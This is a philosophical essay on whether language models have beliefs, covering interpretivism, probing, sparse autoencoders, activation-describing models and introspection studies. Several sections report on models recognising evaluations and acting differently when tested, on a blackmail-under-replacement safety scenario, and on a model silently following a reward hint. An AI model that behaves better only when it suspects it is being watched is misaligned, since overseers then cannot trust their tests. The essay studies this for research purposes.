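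Davidson partly anticipated the appeal to long causal chains. He agreed that somebody's knowledge of dogs must have played a role in the history of a machine that produces "That's a dog", but doubted that it was the right role. But he was thinking of a programmer who puts the answer in, whereas a language model's weights depend on what huge numbers of people wrote, many of them about dogs they had met. Davidson admitted that he couldn't say exactly what kind of history thought requires, so his argument leaves this case open. His argument is also weaker against systems that do more than converse, such as PaLM-E, which Goldstein and Levinstein mention. PaLM-E is a language model joined to a robotic limb, and it can pick up a bag of crisps from a counter on request.

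Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, has a more basic objection. He accepts that nobody can think about Socrates without some causal connection to him, but holds that a thing without such connections could still think. In his view, a brain kept alive in a vat couldn't think about Socrates, but it could do mathematics and dream of a pink elephant. It could even have the concept of a leg, since this requires only knowing what legs do. Davidson would answer that without triangulation nothing fixes what a thought is about, so the brain would have no thoughts. But this answer relies on the argument about the lionesses, which had gaps. If Kuczynski is right, a lack of contact with the world limits what a language model can think about but leaves open whether it thinks.

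### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if she has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. They describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention settles what "bat" meant, rather than her hearers' interpretation.

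The argument applies to more than ambiguous words. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada, and a string of letters belongs to one set of conventions only if something connects it with them. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that one of these concepts leads her to speak. The connection doesn't have to be a conscious thought.

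They think a language model has nothing comparable. The software turns text into numbers, and "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. Developers train the network to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. Because the software chooses each token partly at random, the same question can get contradictory answers. Sita might also word her answer in several ways, but all of them would express the same belief.

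The claim about numbers is true only of the start of the process. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, older systems gave "bank" the same list of numbers whether the text was about rivers or finance, but modern networks revise each word's numbers according to the words around it. A network can therefore be in one state after a passage about caves and another after a passage about cricket, and the difference can affect whether it then produces "wings" or "handle". That is quite close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. They add that such numbers have endlessly many possible interpretations, but the same is true of Sita's brain states, so this can't show that only the model's words lack meaning.

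Philosophers who think reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head have another reply. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is then false, since Gödel proved incompleteness. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think language models get their words in the same way.

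Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker borrows a word's reference only if she intends to. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using it for the emperor. But the aardvark's owner has decided to use the name in a new way. His case shows that an intention can break the connection with earlier speakers, which doesn't mean that a speaker who has made no such decision needs a further intention to maintain it. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no clear argument that models can have even a very slight intention to belong to a linguistic community, so their position is incomplete, though Kripke's example doesn't refute it.

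Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to look for the meaning of a model's words in its mental states. He doubts that language models have mental states with content of their own, but denies that this makes their outputs meaningless. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand hasn't used the sentence, because the language played no part in what it did. A language model's output does depend on a language that already exists. Grindrod borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between speakers who help establish what a name refers to and speakers who use the name once others have established it. On this view, a language model can use names but can't help establish what they refer to.

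### Translation without a believer

If Grindrod is right, a chatbot's sentence can mean that Burundi is south of Rwanda even if nothing believes it. The interpreter's task is then the reverse of what it was with Kurt. Kurt's interpreter could tell that he accepted "Es regnet" before knowing what it meant, and used his acceptance to work out the meaning. With a chatbot, the interpreter already knows what the sentence means in English and has to find out whether anything accepts it.

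The shared language makes translation easier. A network that learned from English text very probably uses "rain" for rain, if it uses the word for anything. But the interpreter still has the other half of the work to do, which is to find out what the network believes, if anything. Stating facts in English isn't enough to show belief, since a railway timetable does the same and we don't attribute beliefs to it. This is easy to overlook because people so often believe what they assert that we hardly distinguish assertion from belief.

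In the Burundi example from *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), Alice asks Bob and then a simple chatbot what country is south of Rwanda, and both answer correctly. Bob knows that Alice asked, wants to tell her something and could check a map, while the chatbot's network continues a text. To make an answer the likely continuation, developers have to put a hidden script before Alice's question, in which a person asks things and a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" answers them. Shanahan concluded that neither the network nor the simple chatbot really has beliefs, because neither can compare its words with anything outside them. This was a reasonable view of the chatbots of 2022. It is less convincing about a system that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after getting an error message, because whether the program runs doesn't depend on what anyone has written about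 it.

### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world. Some of this evidence comes from probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity. They consider the evidence about action indecisive, and that is the evidence that matters to an interpretivist.

They don't think it matters that a chatbot can only produce text, because a person who did everything by text message could still have beliefs and desires. In one study they describe, researchers had chatbots play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had already played the other role. Systems that write software provide better evidence. They divide a large task into steps, run tests,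 and change the plan when a step fails. This is hard to describe without saying that the system believes a certain file contains the error and is trying to fix it.

On the other hand, a user sets the system's goal, and each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones. Rewording a question slightly can also change the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs. If a woman told us on Monday that a bridge was safe, and on Tuesday that it wasn't, only because we had phrased the question differently, we would doubt that she had any opinion about it.

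DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), has the opposite worry, that interpretivism makes it too easy to attribute minds. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks this explanation doesn't describe what is really happening. Dennett could reply that the desire explains only a narrow range of behaviour, as with the missile that chases a flare. This reply is less helpful for language models, whose behaviour is extremely varied.

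DeVita also discusses a compromise that Chalmers has proposed, in which a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a belief, whether or not it has a genuine one. DeVita finds explanations of this kind hollow. They let an engineer predict that a coding system will open the file it quasi-believes to be faulty, but they don't answer Davidson's question. If the interpretation is correct, an interpretivist has no reason to add "quasi".

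### The model, the character and the conversation

How unstable a chatbot seems depends on what the interpreter takes the subject to be. Suppose a chatbot playing a sea captain of 1790 for one user writes "No ship will ever cross the Atlantic in a week", while giving another user the record times of ocean liners. If the subject is the trained network, which produced both replies, it has contradicted itself. If the subjects are the characters, the captain has a false belief that suits his time, and the helpful assistant has a true one. If each conversation is a separate subject, neither subject has contradicted itself, but it remains unclear whether the first believes what the captain says or is only pretending.

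Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), recommended describing a chatbot as playing a character, even when the character is the helpful assistant. Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object and keeps it in mind while answering yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

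An interpreter can return a chatbot to the same point in a conversation fifty times, which he cannot do with a person. If the chatbot says it has an object in mind, but names a key, a spoon and a coin on different reruns, nothing in its behaviour makes one of them the object it had in mind. If it names Paris as the capital of France every time, its answer at least passes this test of consistency. The example of the rabbit in the long grass showed that an interpreter needs to know what a subject would have said in situations that never arose. With a chatbot, he can find out some of this by experiment.

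Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent. One might play chess and want to win while another writes poetry and has no interest in chess, and we could explain what each does by its own beliefs and desires. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers also holds that the thing we talk to is closely tied to the conversation. The trained model takes part in thousands of conversations at once, and different computers may produce successive replies in one conversation, so neither the model nor a particular computer seems to be the thing we talk to.

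Treating the conversation as the subject removes contradictions between conversations, but it leaves the interpreter with very little evidence about each subject. He can get more by studying other conversations with the same model, as Lewis used facts about other people to interpret Karl. The best choice of subject may also depend on what he wants to know. The conversation seems right for making sense of a chess game, since the moves fit together within it, but to predict how a model will behave with new users next week, he needs to know about the network.

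### Signs learned from human writing

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have described a problem in testing for feelings, which they call the gaming problem. Scientists who study whether an animal feels pain look for signs of it, and the signs are informative because the animal doesn't know what the scientists are looking for. But a language model has learned from people's descriptions of their own pain and from discussions of what counts as a sign of it. It can therefore reproduce the signs whether or not it feels anything, even if it isn't trying to fool anyone.

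The same problem arises for belief. The bonobos that pointed to the cup for an ignorant partner couldn't have relied on published descriptions of similar tests. A chatbot that passes a written version of the test may have relied on them, or it may have kept track of what the partner knew. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can score well on a test because its training data included those questions or similar ones. Its score may then collapse when someone rewords the questions slightly.

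People's rankings of replies add to the difficulty, because raters prefer replies that seem sensible to them and developers adjust the network to produce more replies like those. Under the principle of charity, Kurt's interpreter had to find Kurt largely right by the interpreter's own standards. Developers have already trained a chatbot to meet those standards, so it would seem largely right whether or not it had any beliefs. A second interpreter with different opinions would be a useful check on the first, but less useful if both resemble the people whose writing and preferences shaped the chatbot.

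Children also learn from other people how to express their beliefs, and nobody accuses them of gaming. One difference is that a hungry baby reaches for food before it can ask for any, so we have evidence of what it wants that doesn't come from copying others. A better reply to the comparison is that some signs are much harder than others to produce without the ability they are signs of. Anything that has learned from human writing can produce "I see what you mean", but a system that finds a fault in a new piece of software really has found it, whatever text it learned from. Millière and Buckner recommend testing models with new materials and careful controls for similar reasons. The gaming problem is therefore more serious for what a chatbot tells us about its own mind than for what it manages to do.

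### Models that recognise tests

Even a chatbot that had beliefs might not state them. People sometimes lie too, but Lewis's constraint of truthfulness assumes that speakers are normally sincere. That assumption is safe enough for Kurt, who has no reason to deceive a stranger about the weather and whose neighbours can see the rain too.

Goldstein and Levinstein use insincerity to defend the view that language models have beliefs. A model with one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might give different answers in different conversations because what it says differs from what it believes. Its unstable answers would then be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs. But an interpreter who accepts this defence can no longer assume that the model holds true what it asserts, and he has little other evidence of what it believes.

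Some models also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate of such recognition had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They judged this from the reasoning the model wrote before acting. They also found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly against their instructions.

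Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 10% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Testers will find it hiding mistakes in 9.8% of cases if it recognises 2% of tests, about 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%, and only 1% if it recognises 90%, although its behaviour outside tests is the same each time. Models may also recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows, since they could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

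By 2026 this was a practical problem for testers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, reported that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment in early testing. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Testers can try to make their tests more like ordinary use, but this stops helping once a model learns to recognise the new tests.

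Language models may still be sincere most of the time. A chatbot will probably give the same answer about Burundi whether or not anyone is testing it. But the interpreter can't assume that a model is sincere on every kind of question, as he could with Kurt. He needs separate evidence for each kind, and that evidence is hardest to get where he most needs it, on questions about what the model would do if nobody were checking.

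A model's ability to recognise tests is also some of the better behavioural evidence that it has beliefs. If a system acts differently when there are signs of a test, it is natural to explain the difference by what it believes about its situation and what it is trying to achieve. However, human writing often describes people behaving better when they are watched. A model could have learned this pattern from that writing, so the gaming problem arises here too.

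## A language model read from its internal states

An interpreter who can't rely on what a language model writes can instead study what happens inside the network as it produces the text. Nobody could do this with Kurt, but engineers can record every number in a language model because it runs on computers. These numbers include the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, and the activations, which the network computes from a particular text. Each layer produces a long list of activations for every token.

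These systems are still opaque, because nobody can tell what the numbers represent just by looking at them. Suppose one activation is 0.83 when the network processes the last word of "It looks like rain". An engineer can trace exactly which multiplications produced it and which later numbers depend on it, and still have no idea whether it relates to the weather. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode. Lewis's interpreter had the same difficulty with Karl, since knowing every physical fact didn't tell him what to look for.

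### Computational facts and a log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers adds computational facts as a third starting point, alongside Davidson's behavioural facts and Lewis's physical ones. For a language model, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. An interpreter can ignore the voltages in the chips, since the same network can run on different hardware. Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody has complete knowledge of a person's brain, but we have nearly complete knowledge of a network's computations and can test what it would do in other conditions.

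The computational facts alone may not determine what a model's states are about. Hilary Putnam argued that if the lakes of another planet held a different liquid, which its inhabitants could not tell from water, their word "water" would refer to that liquid. A network trained on their writing could have the same weights as one of ours, yet its states would be about something else. Chalmers therefore lets the interpreter use facts about the environment as well. Where these are unknown, he would settle for a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which fits both networks.

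Chalmers's goal is a system for what he calls thought logging, which would take the computational facts as input and list the model's propositional attitudes as they changed. In his example, the log of a chess-playing system records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also has infinitely many other beliefs, such as that it is raining or snowing. Chalmers suggests listing only the currently active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

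A list of a system's active concepts would be easier to produce, but it would leave out what matters most, which is what the system believes and wants. The concepts of killing and of humans could be active in a system that aims to kill humans or in one that aims not to. Identifying a whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or want one to happen. Chalmers calls the search for complete attitudes, such as the belief that an earthquake has happened, propositional interpretability. He thinks it can go ahead before anyone settles whether language models have minds, since even a thermostat has something like a goal. He expects the work to take decades.

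### Reading an Othello board

Some of the clearest results come from networks trained on small artificial worlds. The classic example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li's team described in 2023. They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. The team wanted to know whether the model kept track of the board.

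They trained probes to find out. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results. If the activations are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probe computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and classifies a square as black if the total is above zero. Researchers adjust the w's and b on games where they know what is on the square, and then test the probe on other games. Li's team used slightly more complicated probes, which were small neural networks themselves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of only 1.7%.

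This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but it is weak evidence that the network represents the board. A tree's rings carry information about past droughts, though the tree doesn't use that information. The probe might also be computing the board itself. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the list, because the moves determine the board.

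Li's team therefore tested the effect of changing the activations. In Othello, a player has to trap a line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and one of his own. If three squares in a row hold a black tile, a white tile and nothing, Black can move to the empty square because this traps the white tile. If the white tile were black, there would be nothing in that row to trap. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe would classify a tile as the other colour, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it had received was the same. This is hard to explain unless the network was using the information the probe had found.

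However, Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that the network may rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single model of the game. These heuristics are a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually produce a legal move. There is also no evidence that the network simulates how the game could continue to choose the best move.

### Information and use

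Philosophers have proposed two sorts of principle for what gives a mental state its content. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably carries information about. On a use principle, it represents whatever the system uses it to deal with. Probes roughly correspond to the first sort because they test for information, and interventions roughly correspond to the second because they test for use.

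An account of representation based only on information has difficulty explaining mistakes. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies or bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The interpreter who took "Es regnet" to mean that water was falling removed Kurt's mistake in much the same way. A common solution is that a state represents what evolution or learning has given it the function of detecting. Training could give a network's states functions of this kind.

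Knowing that a model uses an internal state can also mislead an interpreter about what the model believes. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found activations in a middle layer of a language model that helped it to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then adjusted that layer to make the model produce "Rome" instead. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affected more than one sentence. But as Chalmers notes, it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome surely would. The researchers had changed something that affected the model's output but was narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

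Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition and democracy. Use works better for those, but it often leaves several interpretations open, as in the example of Karl's cups of tea. Many theories now combine the two.

Combining them also helps researchers identify mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". If a probe classifies the subject as singular, and changing only that information makes the model produce "are", the error probably came from misrepresenting the subject. Kurt's interpreter could only ask which mistake a person would be more likely to make, whereas these researchers can look for the mistake inside the network. They still need a theory of what the state is supposed to represent to show that it is a false representation and not just a cause of the wrong verb.

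### Black and white, mine and yours

The people who train a probe have to choose its labels. Li's team labelled the tiles black and white, as most people looking at an Othello board would. Neel Nanda and colleagues later labelled each tile by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes could recover the state of the board.

A simplified case shows why the labels matter. Suppose one activation is +1 when a tile belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On Black's turn, +1 means the tile is black, but on White's turn it means the tile is white. Over a whole game, a linear probe that looks for black tiles using only this number will do no better than guessing. Researchers who tried only this probe might conclude that the network had no record of the tile.

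Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" and "white" into "mine" and "yours", so both pairs of labels describe the same boards, just as two temperature scales describe the same temperatures. But "mine" and "yours" give a simpler description of how the network stores the board, and an interpreter who saw only its moves would not know this. Looking inside the network can therefore give a reason to prefer one description when behaviour gives none. This works only if somebody has already thought of the better description, and the interpreter's language limits which descriptions he thinks of.

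Training a separate probe for every proposition would also be impractical, since 100 names and 50 countries give 5,000 propositions about who lives where. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) instead trained one probe to find names, one to find countries, and one to detect which name the network had connected with which country. Together these can recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But the researchers chose in advance to look for people and where they live, so the method would not reveal a thought about anything else.

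Training a probe also requires examples with known answers. Such examples are easy to get for Othello, where anyone can check the board, but much harder to get for most of what people discuss with chatbots. Chalmers adds that it is not obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals, because nobody has an independent list of a model's goals to train them on.

### Sparse autoencoders

With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to choose the labels in advance. They train a small network to reproduce a model's activations after passing them through a middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero. They hope each unit that remains active will correspond to something people can recognise. In 2024 Anthropic used the method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit was active mainly for text and pictures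 about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge.

Somebody still has to say what each unit represents. Just under half of them seemed interpretable, and Claude itself supplied the interpretations, which Chalmers considers somewhat questionable. Other bridges could activate the Golden Gate unit too, so it is unclear exactly what the unit represents, as with the frog's flies and bees. Another unit was active when the model flattered the user. It might represent the idea of flattery, but people often flatter without thinking about flattery, so the unit might just be part of what makes the model do it.

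The method also finds concepts more readily than propositions. Units for Australia and heat might both be active whether a network represents Australia as hot or Australians as disliking heat. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and made the research a lower priority.

### Models that describe activations

Some researchers instead use a second language model to describe activations in words. They take activations from the model they are studying, called the target, insert them into the second model in place of words, and ask it questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer such questions on a wide variety of tasks. They report that these oracles also worked in settings unlike their training and did at least as well as the best existing methods on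 tests that involve finding what is wrong with a model.

An advantage over probes is that nobody has to list the possible answers beforehand. But the describing model knows a lot itself, and may use that knowledge to fill in what the target is thinking. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods for this fault. They first used questions from previous studies, such as which currency a country has. When the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 described its own activations, the better method got 64% of the answers right on average. The model also got 64% when given only the original text and no activations. Another model, Ministral, got 68% with the text alone and 61% with activations. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that the describing model has learned anything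 from the target's internal states.

To separate what the two models knew, the researchers next trained the target on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports, which the describing model had never encountered. Both methods scored 0% on all six kinds of question. In another version, the countries and foods were real, but the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched what one might guess from the people's names. The describing model's answers fitted the unshuffled facts better than the facts the target had learned.

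The researchers also reversed the arrangement, so that the describing model knew facts about the invented people and the target didn't. A faithful description of the target would have contained none of these facts, but the describing model gave the "right" answers between 12% and 50% of the time. It attributed its own knowledge to the target, as a careless interpreter might attribute his opinions to Kurt.

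These experiments used small models and mostly simple questions. The activations may also partly explain the scores of zero, because a linear probe trained on a similar set of invented people identified their attributes only 18% to 38% of the time. The reversed experiment is harder to dismiss, since the describing model supplied facts that the target had never learned. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points to the opposite fault by distinguishing what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is not good evidence that the target lacks it.

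### Rebuilding the activation from the words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a check on the describing model. It writes a description of an activation, and another model then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation represents. The researchers measured success as

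1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

If activations differ from their mean by 10 on this measure and the rebuilt ones differ from the originals by 3, the score is 0.7. After initial training on ordinary summaries of texts, the pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and they ended between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two models might have achieved this with a private code, for instance by using the order of the points to carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a successful round trip doesn't prove that a description is correct. When Kurt and his interpreter each shifted every reference between things and their shadows,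 they also returned to the original sentence without noticing. The initial training on summaries makes such a systematic shift unlikely here, but the researchers could not detect one from the score alone.

Many of the descriptions' specific claims were false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the describing model named a source that the passage didn't mention. It made such false claims at a fairly steady and substantial rate throughout training. Its claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than details, or when it repeated them at several neighbouring tokens. Readers can check these claims against the passage, but they can't check claims about what the target is thinking in the same way.

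Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of those claims by intervening. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbits in the description to mice, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With a strong enough change, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or a related word such as "house" about half the time.

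Adding anything to do with mice might make a model more likely to write "mouse", but another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked the model for a random odd number, but gave it instructions containing a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. This is good evidence that the description had captured something like a belief about the reward, and that the belief affected which number the model gave.

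### When a representation counts as a belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 for deciding whether an internal representation is a belief. Researchers could apply them to a state in which they think a model represents a sentence as true.

| Standard | What it requires | How the state might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where we would expect the model to be right | It treats "Paris is in Italy" as true |
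| Coherence | It fits logically with the model's other representations | It treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as both true |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across different subjects | The method works for cities but not for arithmetic |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to what the model writes |

Accuracy and coherence are close to the two parts of Davidson's principle of charity, so the principle still applies when the interpreter can see inside the subject. Use is a further condition, which Davidson's interpreter couldn't test directly. Uniformity guards against finding a different state for each topic and calling them all "belief".

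Early attempts to find a representation of truth did badly by these standards. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones, and Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A probe that had learned to detect a familiar connection between Paris and France would fail in this way, because it would classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

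Later results are better. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2024 that large enough models represent truth in a simple linear way that carries over between sets of statements, and that changing the representation changes whether a model treats a statement as true. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions in the activations that track truth. One applies to all statements, while the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. Since the two agree for statements without negations, a probe trained only on those could rely on the direction that reverses. This would explain the earlier failures, but it also means that a probe can be very accurate on its training examples without finding a general representation of truth.

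Truth is also hard to distinguish from properties that usually accompany it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that most statements labelled "true" are also reasonable and widely believed by experts. A probe might have found any of these properties. Researchers could separate them using statements that experts are wrong about, but they would have to know which statements those were. Where they share the experts' mistakes, they will label statements according to their own false beliefs.

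### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede think such problems show that internal methods are too fragile to settle what attitudes a model has. They don't object to looking inside models, but they think research should begin with how a model behaves in many different situations. They borrow this argument from neuroscience, where biologists studied how certain fish respond to electrical signals. The biologists used signals that covered the whole fish until they watched fish hunting and realised that prey produce much more local signals. When they switched to local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

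Friedman and Duede's best example about language models uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A woman packing for a mountain hike may take it for granted that it will rain, although she thinks it probably won't, because getting soaked could be dangerous. She accepts that it will rain without believing it, and she wouldn't take it for granted when planning a picnic. Beliefs should change with the evidence but not with what is at stake. A representation could influence what a model writes, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, and still be an acceptance rather than a belief. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can tell which it is only by varying the evidence and the stakes, which training a probe on true and false statements doesn't do.

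This is a good objection to existing probes, but not to reading internal states in general. Researchers could vary the stakes and read the same internal state each time. They would probably learn more than from behaviour alone, because the hiker packs a waterproof jacket whether she thinks rain is certain or merely too dangerous to risk. An internal state that changed with the evidence but not when only the stakes changed would be a much better candidate for her belief than what she packs.

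The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Chalmers includes a network's inputs and outputs among the computational facts, and an intervention counts as evidence of use only because it changes what the network does. He also accepts that one could predict a model's behaviour from its computations without mentioning attitudes, but he wants attitudes because they can explain why a model acted as it did and reveal patterns we would miss in a list of computations. Friedman and Duede think that many practical questions don't need such explanations. They describe a study in which researchers asked language models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then watched which utensils the models chose. After the models had read about the subject or debated it, both their answers and their choices shifted. A company deciding whether to trust a model in long conversations needs to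 know about these shifts, regardless of what the model believes.

Behaviour is least informative when a model acts well because it recognises a test. In a safety test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and nothing it wrote suggested that it suspected a test. An observer who saw only its behaviour would conclude that it had passed. However, descriptions of its activations mentioned a constructed scenario designed to manipulate it. If these descriptions are accurate, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how it would treat a real engineer. Friedman and Duede recognise that models may behave strategically when observed, but they leave open how behavioural tests could allow for this.

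Because nobody can observe the model's beliefs to check the descriptions against them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the circumstances to see whether the descriptions changed too. Signs that the model recognised a test were more common in tests than in ordinary use, where they appeared in only 2 of 50 programming conversations, both about designing tests. The signs became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Friedman and Duede ask for this sort of evidence. It is not conclusive, because the describing model started as a copy of Claude and might itself have recognised the tests from traces of the text in the activations. But the signs also changed as predicted when the researchers altered the target's activations directly, which is harder to explain by the describing model recognising the tests.

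Friedman and Duede are therefore right that researchers need behaviour in varied situations to find out whether an internal method works. But researchers can then use the method where behaviour is the same on either interpretation, as when models decline to blackmail anyone whether or not they recognise a test. This requires assuming that a method checked where the answer was known still works where it isn't. The experiments with invented people are a reason to be careful about that assumption, because the describing models did well on familiar facts and failed completely on facts that only the target had learned.

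## A language model's reports about itself

A describing model can miss what only its target has learned. An alternative is to ask the target directly, since people are usually right when they say what they believe, and a network uses its own activations whenever it writes an answer. But a system can use a state without being able to report it. For example, a woman's brain regulates her blood pressure all day, and she still needs a cuff to find out what it is.

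Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. It had learned from many descriptions of how people write poems, and its report very probably imitated them.

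### The test for privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access. A person knows whether she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, whereas other people have to see her eat or hear her complain. If a language model has this kind of access to its own states, it should describe or predict itself better than another system that has the same evidence about it.

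The comparison with another system matters because a model can describe itself correctly using information that is available to anyone. GPT-4o's statement that it is GPT-4o and comes from OpenAI is correct, but its developers probably put this in its training data or instructions. Another model given the same text could produce the same statement about GPT-4o.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be. If the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it had to reply "u" without writing "Fuji" first. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could produce the answer itself just by ignoring the question and completing the sentence.

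Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To check whether the examples alone explained this gain, they also trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

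| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy when the other model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, so ability can't explain why Llama was better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama. More examples didn't help GPT-4o much, and its accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

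The advantage disappeared on some more important questions. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Models also failed to predict properties of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

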